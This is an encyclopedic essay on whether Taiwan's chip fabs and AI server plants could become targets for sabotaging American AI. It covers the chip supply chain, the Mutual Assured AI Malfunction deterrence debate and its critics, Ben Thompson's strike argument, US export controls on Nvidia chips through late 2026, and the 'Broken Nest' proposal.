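# Taiwan's chip fabs and AI server plants as targets for sabotaging American AI

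## Taiwan's part in AI hardware, and the threat to sabotage a rival's AI

Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and Taiwanese companies assemble many of the servers that hold those chips. American AI developers depend on both. Some analysts argue that this dependence gives the Chinese government a way to slow American AI development without acting on American territory.

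China might disable a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, in Taiwan and say that its target was American AI. The fab could belong to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips for Nvidia, Google and other American designers. China might cut the fab's power, disrupt its control software or hit it with a missile. A spokesman in Beijing could then say that China has no quarrel with the people of Taiwan, and that it acted because the fab supplied an American company that was close to building an AI able to overpower every other state. Could Beijing treat this as sabotage of a rival's AI, separate from its long dispute over the island, and would Taipei, Washington or anyone else accept that description?

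### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip is a processor for training or running AI models, such as an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU) or a Google TPU. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to the notes in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary. Nvidia owns no fab, so it sends its designs to TSMC to be manufactured.

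Nvidia's processors are made on silicon wafers, which are discs 30 centimetres across. Specialist firms such as Shin-Etsu of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan make the wafers by melting purified silicon, drawing it into one large crystal and slicing the crystal. TSMC buys the wafers and builds circuits on them layer by layer. Machines coat each wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto the film, and then etch away or deposit material where the pattern allows. This takes hundreds of steps over roughly three months. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists EUV machines and silicon wafers among the inputs that governments could restrict to keep others from producing advanced chips. Each finished wafer carries several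 dozen copies of the processor, and a saw cuts them into separate pieces, called dies.

An AI processor die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of thin memory dies stacked and connected vertically. Three companies make HBM, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working chip. In TSMC's main method, CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), the processor die and memory stacks sit side by side on a layer of very fine wiring that carries data between them. This assembly sits on a base that connects it to a circuit board. Test firms check the finished chip. A halt in packaging would hold up AI chips just as a halt in the fab would, because the dies could not be joined to their memory.

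The chip then goes to an AI server plant. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, which have plants in several countries, mount chips on boards, add ordinary processors and network links, and fit the boards into racks with their own power supply and, increasingly, liquid cooling. One Nvidia design connects 72 GPUs in a single rack so they can work almost as one machine. Trucks and aircraft carry the racks to data centres, where cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon install them by the thousand. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models there and serve them to customers.

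*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes inspections along much the same supply chain, covering HBM production, the making of processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key inputs such as EUV machines. According to the treaty's notes, the chain is narrow, specialised and hard to copy in secret, though China has an emerging domestic chain of its own. The narrowness that would help inspectors monitor the chain would also help a saboteur disrupt it. The notes add that an AI chip typically serves for only a few years, while a fab can go on producing chips for many. Destroying a fab would cut off future chips but leave installed ones running, whereas destroying a data centre would remove computing power that a developer already has.

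### Three governments on Taiwan's status

Beijing, Taipei and Washington disagree about Taiwan's status. Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is a province of it and that the People's Republic is its only lawful government. In a 2005 law, it reserved the right to use "non-peaceful means" against secession. Taipei, which governs the island under its own constitution as the Republic of China, holds that it already leads a sovereign state and that neither government is subordinate to the other. Washington recognises the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China and "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China, without endorsing it. No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan, but it provides the island with arms under a 1979 act that treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force as a matter of grave concern. In the opening case,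 Beijing's spokesman is therefore explaining why his government disabled a factory in what it considers its own territory to hurt an American customer.

Chips were part of the dispute over Taiwan long before anyone connected them with superintelligence. The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack, because an invader would damage its own economy along with everyone else's and outside powers have a reason to defend their supply. Some writers now argue that the effect has reversed and that the fabs attract an attack.

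### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The Beijing spokesman's reasoning comes from an American paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In it, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that bids for dominance through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage deters such bids. They call this theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

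Hendrycks and colleagues start their argument from superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, would match people across most such tasks. A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has two outcomes to fear. If the rival keeps control of the system, it gains weapons and an economy that no one else can match. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the government's own population. Both outcomes threaten survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect no major power to wait for either.

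Later the same year, Hendrycks developed this reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre. They put most weight on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, had pointed out that China and the United States are probably only months apart in AI, too close for either to achieve a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close. They add that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure a rival such as Russia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who oppose a race altogether in *Against racing to AGI*, reason similarly about such promises. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks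 of a race, and think it most plausible where a state cannot credibly commit in advance not to use AGI to dominate the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder for sabotaging a rival's AI. It begins with espionage, since a state must know what its rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders tamper with a model or with the fabs that make AI chips, or hackers degrade a training run so that the finished system performs worse than its makers expected. The model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert sabotage fails, a state may turn to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants that supply it. Some leaders may then consider physical strikes on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably prove unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, a state threatens targets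 unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes an ordinary confrontation between great powers.

They expect this to bring stability because a large AI project is easy to find and damage. Each government knows that its rival could sabotage its project, so neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed, and the attempt loses its appeal. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also say that it works even if the victim can't prove who attacked, because the risk of losing the project is itself a deterrent.

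Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the arrangement has to be maintained. They say governments should tell each other which steps would provoke which response, place data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and develop ways to inspect each other's projects so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They do not expect the threat of sabotage to keep the peace indefinitely, and see these measures as a route to agreements that states can verify and enforce.

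*Superintelligence Strategy* discusses Taiwan separately from the sabotage threat, in its chapter on competitiveness. It calls Western reliance on the island's chips a "strategic vulnerability" and recommends that the United States build up production at home. This advice is for an American government that might lose its supply, but a Chinese reader could connect the two chapters and see Taiwan's chip industry as a target for sabotage.

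### From data centres to chip supply chains

Other writers have already added chip manufacturing to the list of targets. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" world that closely resembles MAIM. Sabotage in that world ranges from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres "or AI chip supply chains". They also include interference with chip manufacturing among the methods that deserve study. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this idea when they write that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years.

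Barnett and Scher do not propose attacking Taiwan. They want an international halt to dangerous AI development, and they rate the risk of war in a sabotage regime as high. They also imagine states dismantling chip plants by agreement, as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. But the most advanced part of the supply chain that they mention runs through Taiwan, so any plan to disrupt it must account for the consequences there.

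Barnett and Scher cite three precedents for sabotaging a rival's military technology: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber operations against North Korea's, and the Allied sabotage of the German atomic project in the Second World War. The Iranian and North Korean operations targeted the rival's own facilities. The Allied case is closer to a strike on a Taiwanese fab, because the German project got its heavy water from a plant in Norway. But Germany had occupied Norway, the Norwegian government in exile was fighting on the Allied side, and Norwegian commandos carried out the best-known raid. Beijing would not have such consent from Taipei. Barnett and Scher also note that sabotage has typically taken place in wartime, and they wonder whether leaders would order anything as drastic as destroying a data centre in present conditions.

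*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the debate by Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists China's options in order of severity. They are cyberattacks on training runs, deniable sabotage of data centres (for example, by hired criminals who cut fibre-optic cables), assassination of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, tactical nuclear strikes, and a nuclear burst high above the United States that would wreck electronics across the country. None of the options mentions a fab. Taiwan comes up only in an aside, where Delaney notes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over the island. In that scenario, war over Taiwan comes before the attacks on AI, which reverses the order in the opening case.

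### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns information. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that the United States and China cannot watch each other's progress well enough for the theory to work. Governments can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. He cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model of January 2025 surprised American officials because it had needed far less infrastructure than comparable American systems. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and it may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying is also dangerous because an agent who can see a rival's progress can often steal the work as well.

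Arnold argues that misjudging a rival's AI progress in either direction could be disastrous. A government that sees a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service may mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack without cause. A government that misses a breakthrough may be at the mercy of the country that made it. Fear of missing a breakthrough encourages mistaken attacks, and each side may reason that it must strike before the other decides to.

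Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict. They deny that MAIM is to blame, because they think the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without the theory. They also think a rival would have more time to act than critics suppose, since most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. Inspection of data centres and technology that verifies the location of chips could improve matters further. This reply is a persuasive defence against the charge that the theory causes the problem, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether an intelligence report justifies an attack.

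Beijing could easily find a fab in Taiwan, but it would need to know how close some laboratory in California had come to superintelligence, and it could not learn that from anything at the fab. It would also have to attack the chip supply well before the danger was clear, since chips already installed would keep working.

Deterrence usually requires a line that the other side knows not to cross, and critics doubt that AI offers one because its development is gradual. Delaney raises the possibility that the United States might enlarge its training runs in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of an intelligence recursion, and add that vague threats can also deter. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have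 not defined how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed willing to test the threat.

Another group of objections concerns defences against sabotage, which may make things worse. If engineers seal off a data centre's networks and screen its staff closely, espionage and cyberattack stop working, and an opponent who still wants to halt the project has only missiles left. Delaney therefore advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue the highest grade of cybersecurity, because a rival who can still hack has less reason to bomb. Barnett and Scher describe the same dilemma, in which security must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. They also question whether sabotage could succeed repeatedly, since the defender learns from each attack which hole to close.

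In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because they take up so much space and give off so much heat. Protecting them in other ways would take considerable time and effort and divert resources from research. They recommend that states refrain from hardening their projects in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. If a government did so anyway and refused to negotiate, they argue, it would have confirmed its intentions, and others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Those steps would presumably include the strikes that the critics fear, so Hendrycks and Khoja concede much of the objection, at least for a rival who is determined to go on. Better security at an American data centre also wouldn't protect a fab in Taiwan, so an attacker shut out of the data centre might well target the factories that supply it.

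The threat might also fail to deter anybody. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up under threat or ignores the threat and is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can still be useful against a government that will not stop, because threats against the riskiest methods would push it towards safer ones and the cost of protection would slow it down. This claim is more modest than the original one and easier to defend.

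Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that other states may regard it as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They concede that few governments see the building of superintelligence this way today, but expect opinion to change as officials come to understand it. Beijing could use this argument with little change. But it would fit a strike on an American data centre better than one on a Taiwanese fab, because it allows self-defence against the state that is racing, and Taiwan's part in the race is to manufacture what its customers order.

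*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a government would sabotage a rival's AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough. China and the United States also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues nevertheless think that a government might run the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if an intelligence explosion in the rival country were obvious. They also write that an AI race would worsen existing tensions over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to lead to war. They do not discuss a limited strike on the fabs. Their point about nuclear weapons applies with less force to such a strike, since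 Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and no defence treaty with a country that has them.

Delaney estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would act and set American AI back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that all three would happen. They are one analyst's judgement, and multiplying them treats the three steps as largely independent, although Delaney notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a fierce American response. The second estimate also covers everything from hacking upwards, so the chance of a missile attack must be much lower.

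Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce the incentive to attack than rely on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry, including suppliers, robust enough to ride out an attack. For chips, that would presumably mean more fabs and packaging lines outside Taiwan, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend. Their recommendation is slightly at odds with the rest of their theory, because MAIM relies on each side's AI remaining open to sabotage, and every new fab in Arizona would reduce what Beijing could gain by stopping one in Taiwan.

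## The case that an American AI lead makes the fabs a target

The silicon shield protects Taiwan only while China would lose something by destroying the fabs. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than two decades, argues that American export controls have removed much of what China would lose. He thinks that if AI then gave the United States alone a decisive military advantage, China's best move would be to destroy TSMC. He made this argument in his newsletter, Stratechery, in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025) and sharpened it in *TSMC Risk* (January 2026).

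Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) give a related warning in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, published in Lawfare, which covers law and national security. In their account, China goes to war for the island itself, and cutting off America's chip supply is a further gain. Aidan Powers-Riggs works at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and Sam Bresnick at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

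### Thompson's argument for a strike

In the January 2026 Stratechery article, Thompson compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had nuclear weapons, which gave it a dominant military position. The plants that made material for those bombs were in places like Tennessee and Washington State, where the Soviet Union had little hope of hitting them. An American monopoly on advanced AI would depend on fabs across a narrow strait from China. Thompson writes that Chinese missiles could easily destroy these fabs, "even without an invasion".

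He then asks who would suffer if TSMC stopped. Washington acted against the Chinese telecoms equipment maker ZTE in 2018, barred the electronics company Huawei from TSMC's chips in 2020 and imposed controls on AI chips in 2022. Thompson had warned in 2020 that cutting China off from TSMC would weaken the company's value as a deterrent, and by the time of the first Stratechery article he thought this had happened. Huawei was getting its Ascend AI chips from SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker that makes fairly fine circuits on older Western machines by building up each pattern in several passes. Thompson doubted that SMIC could go much further without EUV machines, but he thought China could make up part of the difference with better memory, more data centres and more electricity. The American AI industry, meanwhile, depended completely on TSMC, which made even the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta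 designed for themselves.

Thompson thinks Beijing has held off from moving against Taiwan partly because China's military strength and industry improve its position every year. The prospect of an American military AI, built on chips that China cannot buy, would reverse this calculation. Each further year would bring the United States closer to an advantage that more ships and missiles could not offset, so it would be prudent for Beijing to move "sooner rather than later". In the later article, he describes the move as "taking TSMC off of the board".

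Thompson's argument is strongest if China badly wants TSMC's chips and can't get them, although he writes that China has become "less dependent" on Taiwan. If China were shut out, it would lose little if the fabs were destroyed, because it would already be getting almost nothing from them, while the United States would lose most of its future supply. If China could do as well without TSMC, Chinese companies would be building AI about as good as American AI on their own chips. The United States would then have no decisive lead, and Beijing would have little reason to attack.

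He also words the trigger differently in the two articles. In January 2026 he imagines that only the United States has AI of this kind. A strike on the fabs would then come too late to affect the chips already installed. A year earlier he had written of the *prospect* of such AI, which gives Beijing a better reason to strike.

Thompson expects Beijing to have more than AI in mind. TSMC also runs older fabs, mostly in Taiwan, that make chips for cars, stereos and refrigerators. American companies gave up much of this business long ago, and Thompson thinks the United States would find these chips harder to replace than the most advanced ones, where Intel is only a few years behind. As China builds more of its own capacity to make the older chips, it gains another motive to deprive the United States of Taiwan's. Acting on that motive would mean attacking the American economy at large, so Beijing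 would have to spare the older fabs if it wanted to present its action as a limited move against AI.

### A war for Taiwan that would also cut off the chips

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick start from the premise that Beijing's reasons for avoiding war over Taiwan have weakened. For decades Beijing relied on threats and coercion short of war, partly because it feared American intervention and partly because it hoped the Taiwanese would eventually accept a settlement. But the Taiwanese public increasingly rejects unification, China's armed forces have grown quickly, and political dysfunction in Washington has raised doubts about whether the United States would fight. Xi Jinping has ordered the People's Liberation Army to be ready to invade by 2027.

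Competition over AI adds to these pressures. The United States has a narrow lead in AI models, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick attribute largely to its access to better chips from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders feared that this lead would soon become insurmountable, they might speed up their efforts to take the island. An offensive could then achieve "two strategic objectives at once", unification and a more equal position in AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick say that politics will remain the main consideration in Beijing, with AI as an additional incentive.

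They also describe a shrinking opportunity to slow American AI by cutting off the fabs in Taiwan. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona and has committed more than $100 billion to fabs, packaging plants and a research centre in the United States. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that this will give America meaningful independence from Taiwan before 2030, but a government that wants to use the opportunity has reason to act before these plants grow. The same period includes a Chinese Communist Party congress in late 2027, which may be Xi's last as leader, and presidential elections in both Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

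Thompson takes a slightly different view, that China's overall position improves each year and only the AI race is going against it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that Taiwan's plants become less valuable as targets as production moves elsewhere. These arguments do not establish that Beijing would act before 2030. If AI becomes decisive only after the plants have moved, the opportunity to attack them will have passed before Beijing has a reason to. If Beijing attacks before AI becomes decisive, it will be going to war over a forecast about technology, and those forecasts vary by decades.

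Powers-Riggs and Bresnick give several reasons why Xi might hold back. China has high youth unemployment and a property crisis, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience cast doubt on its army. Beijing may also think that Silicon Valley exaggerates the importance of AGI. They argue only that if Chinese leaders decided they were falling irrevocably behind, the pressure to disrupt American progress could grow, and America's dependence on Taiwan would become a danger to the island.

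A strike alone and a war of unification would both cut off the American chip supply, but they would serve different aims for Beijing. A strike serves only a denial aim, which is to make a rival lose the fabs' output whether or not one gains it. It would leave Taiwan's government and army in place and give its people a new reason to reject unification. A war of unification could also serve a capture aim, which is to take the fabs in working order for one's own use. But Thompson remarks in the first Stratechery article that "foundries don't do well in wars", so the fighting would probably prevent Beijing from capturing them intact.

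Thompson's case also requires AI to be a much stronger motive. Beijing already has other reasons to fight a war of unification, so fear of American AI would only have to tip the decision or bring the date forward. In a strike alone, Beijing would risk war with the United States and gain no territory, so that fear would have to justify the whole risk. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument is therefore easier to believe. But it is less useful to a Chinese spokesman who wants to call the attack sabotage, because nobody could plausibly describe an amphibious landing as an operation against an AI laboratory in California.

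### Thompson's remedy and Amodei's objection

If exclusion from TSMC leaves China with less to lose from an attack, the United States could give it more to lose by letting it back in. Thompson recommends this, although he calls some of his own ideas "downright dangerous". In the February 2025 Stratechery article, he proposes that Washington let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei and others have their own designs made at TSMC. Thompson expects that Huawei would choose TSMC if it could, because TSMC's chips are better and the gap is growing, even if Huawei's founder told Xi that the company needs no outside chipmaker. SMIC would lose orders, and China would feel less urgency to replace foreign chips.

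Thompson would also tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. SMIC relies almost entirely on Western machines for its best process, and loopholes have let Chinese fabs keep buying them. He wants to close these loopholes so that China can't build a substitute for TSMC while it buys from TSMC. He admits that this could push Chinese companies to develop their own machines.

He wants China's renewed dependence to buy time while the United States builds up its own production. He would have Washington subsidise fabs for older kinds of chips and pay part of the cost of Nvidia chips made at Intel. By January 2026 he expected more from competition. He argues in the later Stratechery article that companies rarely pay for insurance against a war that may never come, but that the big cloud companies are already losing sales because TSMC is short of capacity. Those losses might persuade them to help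 turn Intel or Samsung into a serious rival, which would move some production out of Taiwan.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes selling advanced chips to China because he worries about what China could do with advanced AI. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, quoted in Stratechery, he called the sales "a big mistake" and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asks whether Amodei wants the United States to have advanced AI while China does not, and argues that China's best move in that situation would be to destroy TSMC, to stop America from being the only one with advanced AI.

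Thompson concedes that his proposal would "without question, unleash China in terms of AI". He doubts that the controls could have prevented this anyway, and cites DeepSeek, whose models were competitive with GPT-4 despite the restrictions. But there is evidence that the controls hurt. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that DeepSeek had to delay a model because it lacked chips, and that the head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China's computing power was limited. If the shortage is that serious, selling China the best chips would help its developers a great deal.

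The more effective the controls are, the more likely they are to produce the lopsided race Thompson fears, but the more of its lead the United States would lose by adopting his remedy. If the controls have little effect, the United States would lose little, but China is also in less danger of falling hopelessly behind and has less reason to strike. His proposal makes most sense to someone who thinks the controls work and would still give up part of the American lead to lower the risk of war. Amodei objects to giving up that part of the lead, and no change to the details of the proposal would meet his objection, because narrowing the gap between the two countries is one of the ways it is supposed to make Taiwan safer.

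Chinese developers would benefit from the chips within months, but how much the risk of an attack falls depends on how likely one was to begin with. Someone who thinks an attack is very unlikely could accept all of Thompson's reasoning about incentives and still agree with Amodei.

### What China has been able to buy

The United States has since tried a small part of the remedy. In early 2025, Chinese demand was soaring for the H20, a version of Nvidia's H200 with less computing power and memory bandwidth. Nvidia launched another less capable product, the RTX 6000D, in mid-2025, but large Chinese companies showed little interest. They thought it was expensive for what it did and hoped Washington would soon allow something better.

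In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi, Donald Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, put this into effect the following month. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials now judge applications to export the H200 or similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, a company may ship to China no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers for use in the United States, and the exports must not reduce the production capacity available to Americans.

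Another condition requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) that the easier treatment covers only exports from the United States, and the presumption of refusal still applies to exports from other countries. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan must therefore cross the Pacific and come back before a Chinese company can use it, and Washington charges a 25% tariff on the way.

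Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for the controls, justified the change in a BIS statement by saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The official reason had nothing to do with protecting Taiwan. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months, arguing that keeping American companies out of China helped their Chinese competitors. Thompson makes a similar commercial argument alongside his strategic one and welcomed the decision.

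Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that Washington was licensing more buyers in China in July 2026, but that deliveries were still negligible. The first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

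By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which was reluctant to rely more heavily on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because it had not approved large-scale imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and small quantities had come in through intermediaries. Officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers to train models, but wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for running the finished models.

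On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed data-centre products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she did not give a reason or say whether the halt would be permanent. Even at its height, the trade was in older technology. The products belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places the H200 two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips and adds that Washington never agreed to sales of the generation in between.

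Chinese companies would buy more Nvidia chips if they could. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, a workstation product that American rules still allow, for more than $35 billion at list price. Total orders from China exceed 6 million, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia may be able to supply only 5% to 10% of what some partners requested, partly because it plans to use much of its TSMC capacity for its newest data-centre chips. In mainland China, a server with eight H200s cost about three times as much in October 2026 as it had a year earlier.

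This supports Thompson's prediction about Chinese companies, which still prefer chips from Taiwan when they can get them. But Beijing would decide whether to attack TSMC, and it has kept most of the permitted chips out. Thompson's remedy requires the Chinese government to let its industry become dependent again. A government worried about the next American embargo would refuse, and so would one that wanted to keep the option of attacking the fabs, so the refusal does not show which motive Beijing has.

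Finished chips would also give China little stake in TSMC's survival. China, too, would keep its installed chips and lose only those it still expected to receive, and as of November Nvidia had no plans to ship any more under licence. The stockpile in Hong Kong might even reduce the loss, because Beijing could admit those 600,000 chips whenever it chose. Thompson's proposal to let Chinese companies have their own designs made at TSMC would give China a more lasting stake, because those companies would need the fabs every month and would plan their products around them.

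However, a US rule that BIS issued in mid-November 2026 tightens controls on chip manufacturers and packaging companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also restricts the sale of chips to data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Renting had given Chinese developers another indirect interest in keeping Taiwan's fabs running, because a foreign data centre that uses Nvidia chips also needs TSMC for replacements and expansion. That interest should shrink as the rule takes effect.

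Late in 2026, China depended on Taiwan for some AI chips, but American sales had restored little of its earlier dependence. This supports Thompson's diagnosis more than his remedy. If the fabs stopped, China would still lose chips for phones and cars sold there, but access to the best AI hardware gave Beijing little extra reason to protect the fabs.

### What Beijing would have to believe

Even though China has little to lose, Thompson's strike would make sense only if Chinese leaders believed that AI will settle the balance of military power. A large commercial lead for American companies would be unwelcome but hardly worth a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call it debatable whether Xi expects AGI soon, and they see China concentrating on robotics and other applications. They think progress in American laboratories and rhetoric from Washington could change his mind.

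Beijing would also have to believe that it was losing, not just behind, and that it had no safer way to recover. In August 2025 Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put the best Chinese models only a few months behind the American ones, a gap that a government might reasonably hope to close with domestic chips, smuggling or a better trade deal. When Washington tightened its controls in November 2026, Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not agree. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* points out that China could also bring back its suspended ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, or its controls on rare earths. While Beijing has these options, it has little need to fire missiles at a fab. But its behaviour in a trade dispute is only weak evidence of what it would do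 if it thought an American breakthrough was months away.

Finally, Beijing would have to think that losing the plants would change who wins the AI race. The United States already has more installed computing power than China, so it would keep its lead if chip production stopped in both countries. China would benefit only if its own fabs kept producing after the attack, and SMIC's best process depends on Western machines that need parts and servicing. The governments that control those supplies would presumably cut them off.

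New plants in Arizona give Beijing a reason to act before the window closes, but SMIC still depends on foreign machines, so Beijing also has a reason to wait until Chinese suppliers can replace them. Tightening the equipment controls, as Thompson proposes, could therefore help protect Taiwan even if China never buys another chip from TSMC, because it would delay the point at which China could destroy the fabs and still make its own AI chips.

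## The case for destroying the fabs to deter an invasion

Thompson would protect Taiwan by giving China more to lose if the fabs stopped working. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip fabs if China invades. Jared McKinney teaches at Air University, which educates US Air Force officers, and Peter Harris is a political scientist at Colorado State University. Their article appeared in the quarterly of the US Army War College and was its most downloaded paper that year. They wrote in their own names, not for the American military, although Chinese state media later accused Washington of having such a plan.

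### The 2021 proposal

For decades the US Navy could have stopped a Chinese invasion fleet, and Beijing knew it. McKinney and Harris think China's army could now probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with contacts in the navy told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. To regain its old superiority, the United States would have to enter an arms race that it could not easily win.

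"Broken Nest" therefore proposes convincing Beijing that even a successful invasion would do China too much harm to be worthwhile. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. It would replace deterrence by denial, which means convincing Beijing that an invasion would fail. "Denial" here refers to denying China victory, not to denying a rival its chips. The proposal takes its name from the Chinese proverb "Beneath a broken nest, how (can) there be any whole eggs?" Applied to Taiwan, the proverb means that China should expect an invasion to leave nothing there worth having.

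The main target would be TSMC. Washington and Taipei would plan the destruction together, but Taiwan would carry it out. McKinney and Harris note that China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and that Samsung was the only other company able to make the most advanced designs. Without TSMC, Chinese manufacturers would run short of chips during the war and for years afterward. McKinney and Harris think the Communist Party would fear this shortage because its claim to rule rests partly on economic growth.

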